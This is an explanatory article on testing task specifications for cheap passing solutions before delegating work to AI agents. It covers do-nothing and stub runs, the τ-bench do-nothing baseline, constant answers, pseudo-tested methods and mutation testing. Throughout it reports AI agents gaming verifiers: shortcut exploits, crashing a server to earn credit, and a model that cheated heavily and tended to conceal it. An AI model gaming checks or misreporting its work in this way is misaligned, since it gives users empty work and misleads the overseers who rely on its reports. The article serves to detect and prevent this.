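# Probing a task specification for cheap passing solutions before delegating it to an agent

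## What is a cheap passing solution, and why look for one before delegating?

Probing a task specification means testing its acceptance conditions before delegating the job. The person delegating looks for a submission that meets every stated condition without doing the work. If one exists and takes little effort to produce, a pass is weak evidence that the work was done, and the conditions need fixing first.

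The practice matters most with AI agents. An agent is a program built around a language model that takes many steps by itself, such as reading files, writing code and running commands. It may run for hours unsupervised, and it often returns a short summary and a list of passed tests. The person who set the task then has to decide how far to trust them.

### The parts of a specification

A *task specification* consists of the written instruction to the agent and the *acceptance criteria*, the conditions that the submitted work must meet. For example, "Write a program that sorts a list of numbers" is an instruction, and "The output is in ascending order" is an acceptance criterion. The *verifier* applies the criteria and returns pass or fail. For code, it is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the submission on chosen inputs and check the outputs. The verifier can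 also be a person or a language model that judges the work against a list of requirements. A *reference solution* is a submission that the specification's author knows to be correct. One of its uses is to show that the criteria can be met.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) defines a task in nearly the same way, as an instruction, a verifier and a reference solution. It calls a verifier "hackable" if an agent can earn full marks without satisfying the instruction. A *cheap passing solution* is a submission that earns full marks this way and takes much less work than doing the task.

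### Two sets of submissions

Of all the submissions an agent could hand in, the task's author would want some (the set W) and the verifier accepts some (the set A). With a perfect specification, W and A are the same set. In practice, they only partly overlap. A submission in A but not in W is a *false acceptance*, meaning wrong work that passes. A submission in W but not in A is a *false rejection*, meaning correct work that fails. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "outcome validity" for the case where a positive result and real success coincide, and warns that poorly built tests err in both directions.

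If a sorting task's only criterion is "the output is in ascending order", a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

A criterion nearly as weak appeared in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which asked language models to write programs along with machine-checked proofs that the programs met a formal specification. One specification, for sorting a list and removing duplicates, required ascending order and had a second condition that seemed to tie the output to the input: a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. A model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. An empty output contains no numbers, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number and the condition holds. The proof was valid because the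 error was in the condition itself. Requiring separately that the output contain the same numbers as the input and that no number occur twice in it would have ruled out the empty list.

This was not an isolated case. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful submissions by hand and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak. They note that these specifications still define valid tasks, but not the intended ones.

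*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) examined formal specifications that language models had written for programming problems. One problem called for pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1, but the model's specification checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so it accepted the pair (3, 6). For another problem, a model made the opposite error and described the permitted output in such a complicated way that the specification rejected correct solutions.

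The two sets are hard to compare because A exists as a program and W exists only in the author's head. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, get around this by using a working program in place of the author's intent. Their example is a function that returns the largest number in a list, with the condition that the result be no smaller than any element. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, that condition allows the answer 100. They can detect this automatically because they already have a program that returns 5, and they state that their measure compares a specification with an implementation and does not infer intent. Someone about to delegate a task usually has no such program. A machine can generate candidates from A, but a person has to judge whether each one does the job.

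That is one reason to look only for the cheap members of A outside W. The full set is enormous, because any finite set of tests accepts programs that fail on inputs the tests never try. But a program with a subtle bug takes about as much effort to write as a correct one, and usually comes from an honest attempt at the task. Returning an empty list takes almost no effort. If an empty list passes, then passing is no longer evidence that a solution works, and an agent that gets stuck on the real problem can easily submit the empty list instead.

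### Why the search comes first

An agent working towards a pass searches through possible submissions, and it may find a gap in the specification before the author does. NIST, the US standards institute, traces the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Unless developers design the training tasks carefully, the model settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which is called reward hacking. In late 2025, NIST wrote that an evaluation's tasks and scoring must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. It finds gaming especially hard to prevent with agents, because an agent that can write and run code has many more ways to reach a result.

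NIST also does not consider whether the model knew it was breaking the rules, because only the violation of the evaluator's intent matters to the measurement's validity. The same applies to delegated work, where an empty list is useless whether the agent took a shortcut or misread the instruction.

Hamin and Edelman, who work at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's own logs for cheating. In one set of security tasks, an agent had to cause a stated outcome on a test server by using a particular known vulnerability. Some agents instead took the server down with a generic overload, and the scoring gave them credit. This accounted for at least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark; on two others the lower bounds ranged from 0.1% to 0.3%. The instructions for the same tasks were also too strict in one respect. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing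 evaluation cheating* reports that they forbade looking up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, although the centre considered it reasonable to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. CAISI reworded that rule to permit the download and added another stating that an attempt fails if it causes the outcome without using the named vulnerability.

The clearest example of discovering the gap afterwards is from June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long people would need for them, not by how long the agent runs. METR counts it as cheating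 when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
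| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts 270 hours at nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Specialists with the complete data could not get a reliable answer afterwards, and someone with only one finished job and a passing check is in a worse position to judge. METR also believes the exact wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. It does not measure that effect here, but the wording is the part of the problem a delegator controls.

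The agent's report is weak protection against a cheap passing solution. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour, and even an honest agent will report that all tests passed, because they did. Fixing the specification before the run takes a line or two. After the run, someone has to notice that the result passes without doing the task, work out why, change the criteria and have the work redone, perhaps along with whatever others have built on it.

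Some newer models appear to exploit verifiers less often, but better behavior doesn't fix a verifier that accepts wrong or incomplete work. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language-model judges search 3,810 passing runs for deliberate exploitation. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the share of compared tasks with confirmed exploitation rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive because the conditions of the runs differed, and on another benchmark Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor. They count separately the unearned passes that showed no evidence of exploitation, where the verifier accepted wrong or incomplete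 work.

Zhong and colleagues had three leading models look for shortcuts in 1,968 benchmark tasks and found 323 (16%) that a model could pass without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives a later count of 409 out of 1,860 (22%). Models that nobody has asked to cheat use such shortcuts much less. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, includes an audit of 712 ordinary runs on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. Counting shortcuts as failures lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%, so about 24 of the 500 passing runs had used one. On these figures, most shortcuts go unused most of the time. That supports a probe of a few minutes for a small task, but it is little reassurance for a large one.

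### Benchmarks and everyday tasks

Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of task specifications with verifiers attached. Researchers run each one many times, with many models, and keep the logs, so they can count false acceptances, which hardly anyone does in ordinary office work.

A one-off task at work, by contrast, often has no reference solution, since a person who already had the finished work would not delegate it. It is also usually run only once, so a rate of a few per cent does not show whether that result is sound.

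Benchmarks and delegated tasks also have different purposes. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, observes that a prompt is meant to help the agent succeed, while a benchmark is meant to find out whether it can. An agent that looks up the answer defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but at work it may have done exactly what its user hoped. In the *K2-Horizon* audit, nine of the shortcut runs copied a fix or solution from a public repository, and only two were classified as manipulating the grader. Benchmark figures for "cheating" therefore include a good deal of behavior that wouldn't bother someone delegating a task. On the other hand, benchmark authors probably take more care over their verifiers than someone who quickly writes three criteria.

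Finally, everyday work often has a human reader at the end. METR (2026), published in March, notes that benchmarks are "clean and verifiable in ways the real world is not". In its study, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing which changes came from AI. They would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is corrected for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to feedback, so the figure may be too high or too low for today's models. The maintainers rejected some changes for style and others because the code did not fix the problem. In effect, they applied acceptance criteria that the tests did not include. Such a reader catches many false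 acceptances but has to read everything, which is the work delegation was meant to save.

### Three probes

Three probes look for cheap passing solutions before the agent starts, and they differ mainly in how much effort they take. The simplest is to submit nothing, or a stub (a placeholder with the right name and form that does none of the work), and see whether the verifier accepts it. Mutation testing takes more effort, since it introduces small faults into a correct solution one at a time and counts how many the tests catch. The most demanding probe is to ask a second model for the easiest submission that will pass.

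## Would an empty, stub or half-finished submission be accepted?

Before the agent starts, the person delegating runs the verifier on the unchanged starting state (the do-nothing submission), which must fail, and on the reference solution, which must pass. This is the easiest probe, and it needs no second model or special software.

Checking a verifier takes two runs, one on an empty submission and one on the reference solution, because it can get either one right by accident. A test script that crashes on a missing library rejects everything, including an empty submission. A test runner that finds no tests may report no failures and so accept everything, including the reference solution. A verifier that gets both runs right must at least be responding to some difference between untouched and finished work.

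If the do-nothing submission passes, the starting state already meets the criteria, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. If the reference solution fails, the fault may lie in the verifier, the set-up (such as a wrong path or too short a time limit) or the reference solution itself. If the reference solution passes, that shows only that one correct submission can pass. Others may still fail, for instance because the tests expect the reference solution's exact wording.

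A stub can pass where a do-nothing submission fails. In the earlier sorting task, the starting state contains no sorting function, so the test program stops with an error when it tries to call one, and the do-nothing submission fails for a reason unrelated to sorting. A stub with the right name that always returns an empty list avoids the error and passes, because an empty list meets the ascending-order criterion, so only the stub reveals the problem. Other tasks, such as correcting a record in a customer database, have nothing to stub out, and the concern is whether the unchanged state passes.

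| Submission | Correct result | What the wrong result means |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, unchanged | Fail | The starting state already meets the criteria |
| Stub | Fail | The criteria cover names and form but not results |
| Same answer for every input | Fail | The test inputs do not vary the right answer enough |
| Reference solution with one part removed | Fail | No criterion depends on that part |
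| Reference solution | Pass | The verifier, the set-up and the reference solution disagree |

### The airline tasks in τ-bench

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests agents on customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and calls functions that read or change a database. At the end, the verifier compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks it also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies.

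Some of the airline's customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse. A refusal doesn't change the database, so the correct final state is the same as the starting state. If the task also has no required text, the verifier checks nothing else, and an agent that returns an empty response passes.

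Zhu and colleagues ran such an agent on both τ-bench domains. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50). An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks.

An agent that tries to do the job can score lower than one that does nothing because it can make mistakes on these tasks. If it gives in to the customer and cancels the ticket, the database changes and it fails. The do-nothing agent never makes that mistake. τ-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, which is meant to reward reliability. A GPT-4o agent passed about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt but only about 25% in all eight attempts. The do-nothing agent's score is the same for any k, so it looks better by comparison as k increases.

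The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 newer models on the 50 airline tasks with a single agent program, and at least seven scored below the agent that does nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached 54%, but GPT-5 at medium effort got 30%, OpenAI's o3 got 20% at a cost of about $45, and DeepSeek R1 got 10%. These results show why a score needs a do-nothing baseline next to it, though they are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because the models date from 2025 and some of the tasks had faulty answer keys. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors publish a do-nothing baseline.

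The baseline also shows how to split a τ-bench score between the 19 tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing and the 31 that require some action or reply. An agent could score 36% by getting 18 refusals right and failing everything else, or by carrying out 18 changes correctly and giving in to every forbidden request. Someone choosing an agent for a real airline would want to know which of these the score reflects.

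Adding a required text would repair the tasks only if the agent could not produce that text without doing the work. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that dumps the entire database into its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few tasks require text as short as "4". Requiring a refusal is better, but a stub that answers every customer with "I'm sorry, our policy does not allow that" would then pass the same tasks.

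*τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, has two kinds of criteria that could help. One is a plain-language statement about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". The other, action matching, requires certain function calls to appear in the conversation record. Requiring a look-up of the booking would reject both the empty agent and the stub, but might also reject an agent that found the fare rules another way. Another option is to pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and accept an agent only if it handles both correctly.

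The airline tasks did not get this repair. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that version 0.2.0 of the successor benchmark, from October 2025, still used the database comparison and the required-output check for airline and retail tasks. Version 1.0.0, from March 2026, kept both for the airline tasks. An empty response therefore still passes any airline task that has no required output and whose correct actions change nothing. The number of such tasks may no longer be 19, because the March release also changed the correct actions or customer scenarios of some tasks.

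The retail tasks changed more. Version 1.0.0 scores 112 of them with the database comparison plus plain-language statements that a language model judges. Only 40 of the 112 have any statements, so the database comparison is in effect the whole test for the other 72.

The same gap appears when a language model is the judge. Some questions in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, have no answer, and the expected reply is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an empty reply to these questions as correct. Any specification in which "nothing to do" is sometimes the right outcome has this weakness, including ordinary requests such as "correct any errors in this spreadsheet" or "flag any invoices that look wrong". If the spreadsheet has no errors, an agent that never opened it returns the correct file. One remedy is to ask for evidence of the check, such as a list of the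 invoices with the figure compared for each.

### Practices that build the check in

Programmers have used a version of the do-nothing run for decades. In test-driven development, the programmer writes a test before the code and runs it to confirm that it fails. If it passes, it checks either something the program already does or nothing. Careful programmers also read the error message. If the test failed because a function doesn't exist yet, the failure doesn't show that the test checks the function's result, so they add a stub, confirm that the test fails on the wrong value, and then write the real code. The routine takes a minute and covers both the do-nothing run and the stub.

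SWE-bench, the collection of software repair tasks behind several later benchmarks, applies the same rule to existing code. Its builders collected real problem reports from open-source projects and the changes that resolved them, then ran each project's tests on the code before and after the change. A task needs at least one *fail-to-pass test*, which fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The remaining tests pass both before and after, and they catch damage to features that already worked. Only the fail-to-pass tests would therefore reject a submission that changes nothing, though they can still accept a wrong fix.

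Requests of the form "improve this without breaking anything" need the same care, since untouched code breaks nothing. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built 69 programming jobs, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on the same code. In 18 of the jobs the agent has to make a software library faster while its outputs stay the same. The verifier multiplies two terms:

reward = c · v

Here c is 1 if the outputs are correct, and v is 1 if the measured speed-up exceeds that of the reference solution. Otherwise each is 0. The untouched library gets c = 1 and v = 0, so it earns nothing. The other run, a replay of the reference solution, could fall just short because timings vary a little from run to run and the threshold is the reference solution's own measured speed-up, with no margin.

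Other jobs move an old web application to newer versions of its framework. The verifier replays recorded behaviour of the original application. The unchanged application would pass that test, so the verifier also checks which version the running program uses. Each request in a chain starts from the code that the agent wrote for the previous request, so the do-nothing submission is different each time. Zeng and colleagues test the new requirements of each step with cases that the previous step's code fails. To guard against an empty test run, they also score a step zero if the program does not build or a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should.

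Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, requires task authors to run both a do-nothing agent and the reference solution before a task is accepted. Outside users can repeat the two runs to screen other people's tasks. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* when they sampled 734 tasks from six collections, including Terminal-Bench 2.0. They kept a task only if the reference solution got full marks and doing nothing got zero, and otherwise took the next one on the list. For a collection that publishes no reference solutions, like one of these six, the second run needs a substitute, such as the work of a model that has passed.

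Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, go further and generate the instruction, starting database, reference solution and verifier from one formal description. An expert describes a business process, such as ordering parts to fill customer orders, and an engineer turns it into formal constraints with a quantity to optimise. A solver then finds a best solution. Rana and Ivanov made 300 tasks this way in Odoo, a widely used business program. On all 300, a do-nothing agent scored zero and a replay of the solver's solution got full marks.

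The zero matters because the verifier gives partial credit. Of the 100 points, 25 are for satisfying constraints, and many constraints in this kind of work are limits. An agent that orders nothing stays within budget and uses no forbidden supplier, so a careless scoring scheme would give it points. Anyone who splits a job into ten criteria and accepts the work at seven should also test a do-nothing submission, since some of the criteria may be met before the work begins.

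But using a single source also makes the two runs weaker evidence. If the formal description contains a wrong business rule, the reference solution and the verifier share the mistake, so the reference solution still passes, the idle agent still fails, and the runs don't reveal the error. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that the constraints can encode incorrect logic. One of their additional checks looks for agents that satisfy every constraint and still report a better result than the solver's proven optimum. That should be impossible, so when it happens, either the description is wrong or the verifier accepts solutions it should reject.

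In τ-bench the reference run is a weak check for a similar reason. The answer key's actions produce the database that the verifier expects, so replaying them passes almost automatically, even if the key is wrong. The leaderboard that ran the 14 models also offers a cleaned set of 26 airline tasks. Its *Benchmark* page gives reasons for leaving out the other 24, including answer keys with the wrong passenger details and keys that cancel flights that must not be cancelled under the policy. Those keys would have passed a replay, and someone had to read the policy to find them. The reasons given concern faulty keys and unclear tasks, so the selection does not fix the tasks that accept an empty submission.

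If an empty submission fails, the criteria may still not test the right thing, or even check the content of the work. For example, a criterion that only requires a file called "report" to exist will reject an empty folder but accept a blank file with that name. The next submissions to try are therefore ones that contain something but took almost no work to produce.

### Constant answers

A stub that ignores its input and always returns the same answer will pass if that answer is correct for every test input. Generating the test inputs at random does not rule this out.

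KernelBench asks models to write faster versions of numerical routines for graphics processors. Its verifier feeds random numbers to the submitted routine and to a trusted one and compares the results. Zhu and colleagues found that for some routines the comparison reveals nothing. One ingredient of such routines is the function relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

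relu(x) = max(0, x)

A program that always returns zero will pass a test of relu if every input to relu is negative. KernelBench tested relu(x − 2) on uniformly distributed random inputs. If these lie between 0 and 1, x − 2 is always negative and the correct output is always zero. More random inputs from the same range would not catch the stub, but a single input of 3 would, since the correct output is then 1.

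Another KernelBench routine computes the mean of a softmax. Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A program that returns 0.25 for every list of four numbers is therefore correct and very fast, and no choice of test input would make it fail. The fault lies in the task, whose author presumably wanted a fast softmax but asked for a quantity that can be found without computing one.

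The person setting the task can check for both problems before anyone submits by running the reference solution on all the test inputs and looking at the outputs. If most of the outputs are the same value, a submission that always returns that value will pass most of the tests.

How much variety the tests need depends on the scoring. Suppose a program has to decide whether an email address is valid, and 90 of the 100 test addresses are valid. A program that always answers "valid" scores 90%. A single invalid address is enough to reject it if every test must pass, but if the passing score is 85%, it is accepted even though it gets all ten invalid addresses wrong.

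Zeng and colleagues met this problem in a task that asks for a program to compute the layout of web pages. One of the required output values, "display", is "block" for most elements, so a program that always prints "display: block" is usually right about that value. Their verifier gives credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct, which constant output cannot achieve. A second task asks for an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for the language Lua. Lua test programs often check their own results with assert, a command that stops the program if a condition is false. An interpreter whose assert never stops anything would run all of these tests to the end, so the verifier includes programs that must stop with an error.

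The Lua case is easy to overlook because the tests look thorough. Each one may check dozens of conditions, but if the interpreter controls what happens when a condition is false, all the checks can be disabled at once. The remedy is to include a test that should fail. Likewise, the specification for a form checker, spam filter or contract reviewer needs at least one bad item that the agent's product must reject.

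### Half-finished submissions

Many poor submissions contain most of the work but are missing one part. To find out whether the verifier would accept such a submission, the person delegating can remove parts of the reference solution and run the verifier on what is left.

For program code, the procedure is *extreme mutation*. A tool empties one method, making it return a fixed value such as zero if it needs to return something, and runs all the tests. It then restores the method and empties the next. A method is *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but none of them fails when its code is removed. An agent could leave such a method as a stub and still pass. Because the tool makes only one or a few variants of each method, extreme mutation takes much less computation than mutation testing with small faults.

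Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, can be high even when some methods are pseudo-tested. Suppose a test places an order, which calls a method that sends a confirmation email, but the test checks only the order total. The email method counts as covered because the test executes it, but the test would still pass if somebody deleted the method's body.

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) introduced the idea of pseudo-tested methods in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* and measured what proportion of the methods covered by tests in open-source Java projects were pseudo-tested. They judged the proportion acceptable for unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time, but not for system tests, which run large parts of a program at once. A system test executes many methods and usually checks only a few final results, so most of what it runs can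 go wrong without the test failing. Running an agent's program to see whether the output looks right is a system test, so it can miss errors in the same way.

Vera-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-Tested Methods*, repeated the experiment with a different tool on more than 28,000 methods. They found pseudo-tested methods in every project they examined, including well-tested ones. They then studied 101 of these methods in detail and found that, for most of them, the developers would not have thought the missing test worth writing. Removing some methods does little harm. For example, a method that stores results to avoid recomputing them can be removed without changing any output.

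In a semiconductor industry case study, Betka and Wagner (2021) compared extreme mutation with traditional mutation testing on a large project with more than 11,000 unit tests. They also analysed 25 pseudo-tested methods and interviewed two experienced developers. Extreme mutation's shorter running and analysis times made a noticeable difference in practice. They proposed that coverage reports highlight pseudo-tested code so that programmers see it while writing tests. Two interviews are weak evidence of what developers want, but the proposal also suits someone writing acceptance criteria, who needs the same information while writing them.

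The developers' lack of interest does not fully apply to delegated work. They were asked about existing code that presumably worked, where a missing test is a risk for the future. When an agent has yet to write the code, the method may never exist in a working form. The person delegating should ask whether they would mind if this part were missing. They might not mind losing the stored results, but they would mind losing the confirmation email, so the email needs its own criterion.

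Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024) deleted one statement at a time instead of emptying whole methods, which finds gaps that extreme mutation misses. If a method calculates a price and records it in a log, but the tests check only the price, emptying the method makes a test fail, so the method counts as tested. Deleting only the line that writes the log makes no test fail, which shows that the log is unchecked. This approach takes many more runs. For a small task, a person can get most of the benefit by deleting the four or five parts they care about.

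The same operation works on jobs that are not a single program. Huang and colleagues, who also screened existing tasks, had a language-model agent create 105 long terminal tasks, most with six segments that each build on the last. Every segment has a *key step*, where the usual approach fails in that particular environment. In one task, the agent has to pack an installation into an archive that works on another machine. A plain archive unpacks without error, but its files still contain the full paths of the original location, so the software won't work elsewhere until the agent changes them. If the agent skips this step, the archive looks finished and would meet a criterion that it must exist and unpack.

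For each segment, the creating agent had instructions to write checks that fail both before work begins and when everything except the key step is done. Huang and colleagues then tested the checks by replaying the reference solutions with parts removed. They did not count a crashed check script as a rejection.

| Change to the reference solution | Checks that should fail | How often they failed |
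|---|---|---|
| Segment not yet started | This segment's | 601 of 602 (99.8%) |
| Previous segment skipped | This segment's | 462 of 501 (92.2%) |
| One required event removed, such as a restart | This segment's | 158 of 165 (95.8%) |
| Key step removed | This segment's | 598 of 604 (99.0%) |
| Key step removed, next segment then carried out | The next segment's | 421 of 500 (84.2%) |

The 99% for key steps is high partly because the same agent chose the key step, marked it in the solution and wrote the check to detect it. The agent never saw the replay results, and nobody selected tasks based on them, so the figure is a fair test of whether the agent followed the instruction. It is weak evidence about the other steps in each segment, which nobody removed one by one.

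Some of the rules for writing those checks are useful beyond terminal tasks. A check has to test the running software with its own tools, so a database must answer a query and a service must respond to a client. If the instruction asks for an event such as a restart, the check looks for a trace that the software itself keeps, such as a later start time. A file in which the agent reports the restart does not count, because an agent that never restarted the service could write the same file.

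In 79 of 500 cases (the bottom row of the table), the next segment passed its checks even though the key step before it was missing. For anyone who delegates a long job and checks only the end, a working final stage is therefore only moderate evidence that the earlier stages were done properly. Huang and colleagues use the last segment's checks to re-examine the results of all the earlier segments. Someone with a six-stage job can do the same by writing one criterion for each stage and applying all six to the final state.

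## How does mutation testing measure whether tests tell right from wrong?

Removing a whole part of a correct solution shows whether the tests depend on that part. Mutation testing makes much smaller changes, such as turning "at least 50" into "more than 50", and counts how many of them make a test fail. Each changed copy of the solution is a *mutant*, and one that passes every test is a *surviving mutant*. If the change affected what the program does, a surviving mutant is a false acceptance, because the tests passed a program with a known fault.

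### The procedure

The starting point is a correct solution and a set of tests that it passes. The rest is a loop:

1. Make one small change to the solution.
2. Run the tests.
3. Record whether any test fails.
4. Undo the change.
5. Repeat with a different change.

A person can mutate a short program by hand, but most tools apply a fixed list of rules, called mutation operators. The rules in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) are typical. They replace a constant, replace an operator, alter a branch condition, or delete a statement.

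Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery but delivers free to members who spend at least 50. A function adds up the prices in a loop, checks whether the total is at least 50 and the customer is a member, and returns the total with or without the 5. Its two tests check that a member who buys one item at 60 pays 60, and that a non-member who buys one item at 20 pays 25.

| Change to the function | Result with the two tests | A test that rejects it |
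|---|---|---|
| "At least 50" becomes "more than 50" | Survives | A member buys one item at 50 |
| "And" becomes "or" | Survives | A non-member buys items at 40 and 20 |
| The loop stops after the first item | Survives | A non-member buys items at 40 and 20 |
| The free-delivery case returns nothing | Rejected | A member buys one item at 60 |
| The delivery charge of 5 becomes 0 | Rejected | A non-member buys one item at 20 |

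The tests reject two of the five mutants. Two more tests, a member buying one item at 50 and a non-member buying items at 40 and 20, would reject the other three. The surviving mutants are the most useful result, because each one shows a missing test.

The two original tests run every line of the function, giving 100% code coverage, but they miss three of the five faults. The security company Trail of Bits writes in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* that coverage "measures execution, not verification". The company says mutation testing exposed a severe vulnerability in the Arkis protocol, a piece of blockchain software, that would have let attackers drain funds and that the coverage figures had not revealed. Coverage is still worth measuring first, because it takes a single run and any line that no test executes is unchecked.

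Mutation testing runs the tests once per mutant. Trail of Bits gives the example of a five-minute test suite and 1,000 mutants, which would take 83 hours. Its tools save time by trying the crudest change first. They replace a statement with one that aborts the program, and if the tests still pass, no test reaches that line, so the tools can skip subtler changes to it. Next they delete the line, and only then swap its operators. Testers can also save time by running a few fast, relevant tests on every mutant and the whole suite only on the survivors. A small delegated task rarely needs any of this, because running a two-second suite on fifty mutants takes under two minutes.

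### The mutation score

The *mutation score* is the share of usable mutants that the tests reject:

mutation score = rejected / (generated − not compiling − duplicates − equivalent)

Suppose a tool generates 50 mutants. Four don't compile, so the tests can't run on them. Two duplicate other mutants and would count the same fault twice. Four are *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original code. Excluding these leaves 40. If the tests reject 30 of them, the score is 30/40, or 75%, and the other ten are faults the tests miss.

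In the shop example, changing "at least 50" to "more than 49" produces an equivalent mutant if all prices are whole numbers. If prices can have decimals, the two versions treat a member's order of 49.50 differently, and the mutant is an ordinary fault. So whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on which inputs the specification allows. An author who can't decide whether a mutant is equivalent has probably found something the instruction doesn't specify.

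Programs can recognise some equivalent mutants but not all of them, because no program can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically on all inputs (the problem is undecidable). A person therefore has to check the surviving mutants, but many researchers skip this step. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, treat the number of equivalent mutants as negligible and leave them in the denominator. In the example above, that would give 30/44, or 68%. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5–20% of generated mutants are equivalent. At the upper end of that range, a perfect test suite would have an uncorrected score of only 80%.

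The score covers false acceptances only. Tests that expect the reference solution's exact wording can score very high and still reject correct work.

### Two assumptions about mistakes

Mutation testing uses artificial faults, but the person delegating cares about the faults that will actually occur. Early work on the method made two assumptions that connect the artificial faults to the real ones.

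One assumption is that a competent programmer wrote the program. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues wanted a finite set of test inputs such that a program that is right on all of them is right on every possible input. For a task with unlimited inputs, no such set exists without some restriction on the program, because someone can always write a program that stores the right answers for the test inputs and returns nonsense for everything else. Budd and colleagues therefore exclude "pathological" programs and consider only those written by a competent programmer who understands the task well. They assume that if such a program is wrong, it is close to a correct one.

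The other assumption is the *coupling effect*. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. If both assumptions hold, a suite that rejects small artificial faults should also reject most real ones.

An agent looking for the easiest way to pass does not fit the first assumption. This is an inference from the definition, not an experimental result, since Budd and colleagues had in mind human programmers who were trying to get the answer right. With its two extra tests, the shop's suite rejects all five mutants and scores 100%. A program that stores four answers, one per test, also passes. The assumption was meant to exclude such programs. No small change to the correct function produces this one, so no amount of ordinary mutation would have found it.

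Stubs are also far from any correct solution, but the coupling effect helps here. Tests that reject a function for being slightly wrong about delivery will normally reject one that always returns zero. A gap that lets a stub pass also tends to let some mutants survive. In the sorting task where the only criterion is ascending order, a mutant that drops the last number survives because no criterion requires the output to keep every input number. The same omission lets a stub that returns an empty list pass.

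If the mutation score is low, the tests may therefore accept both honest mistakes and stubs. A high score makes it unlikely that a stub will pass, but it is little evidence that the tests will reject stored answers, which an agent can write whenever it can see the tests or guess their inputs.

### Do artificial faults behave like real ones?

Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on real bugs. They went through the histories of five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines, and isolated 357 bugs together with their fixes. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites from the developers' own tests, 480 pairs in total. The two suites in a pair were identical except that one included a new or strengthened test that exposed the bug. They then generated 230,000 mutants and checked whether the suite that caught the bug also rejected more mutants.

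The mutation score went up in 362 of the 480 pairs (75%), while statement coverage, the share of statements that the tests run, went up in only 222 (46%). Of the bugs, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant.

The connection depends on very few mutants, though. When the added test didn't raise coverage, it rejected two more mutants on average. A suite that catches a given bug may therefore have almost the same score as one that misses it, so someone checking a specification would be mistaken to stop reading the surviving mutants once the score looks good.

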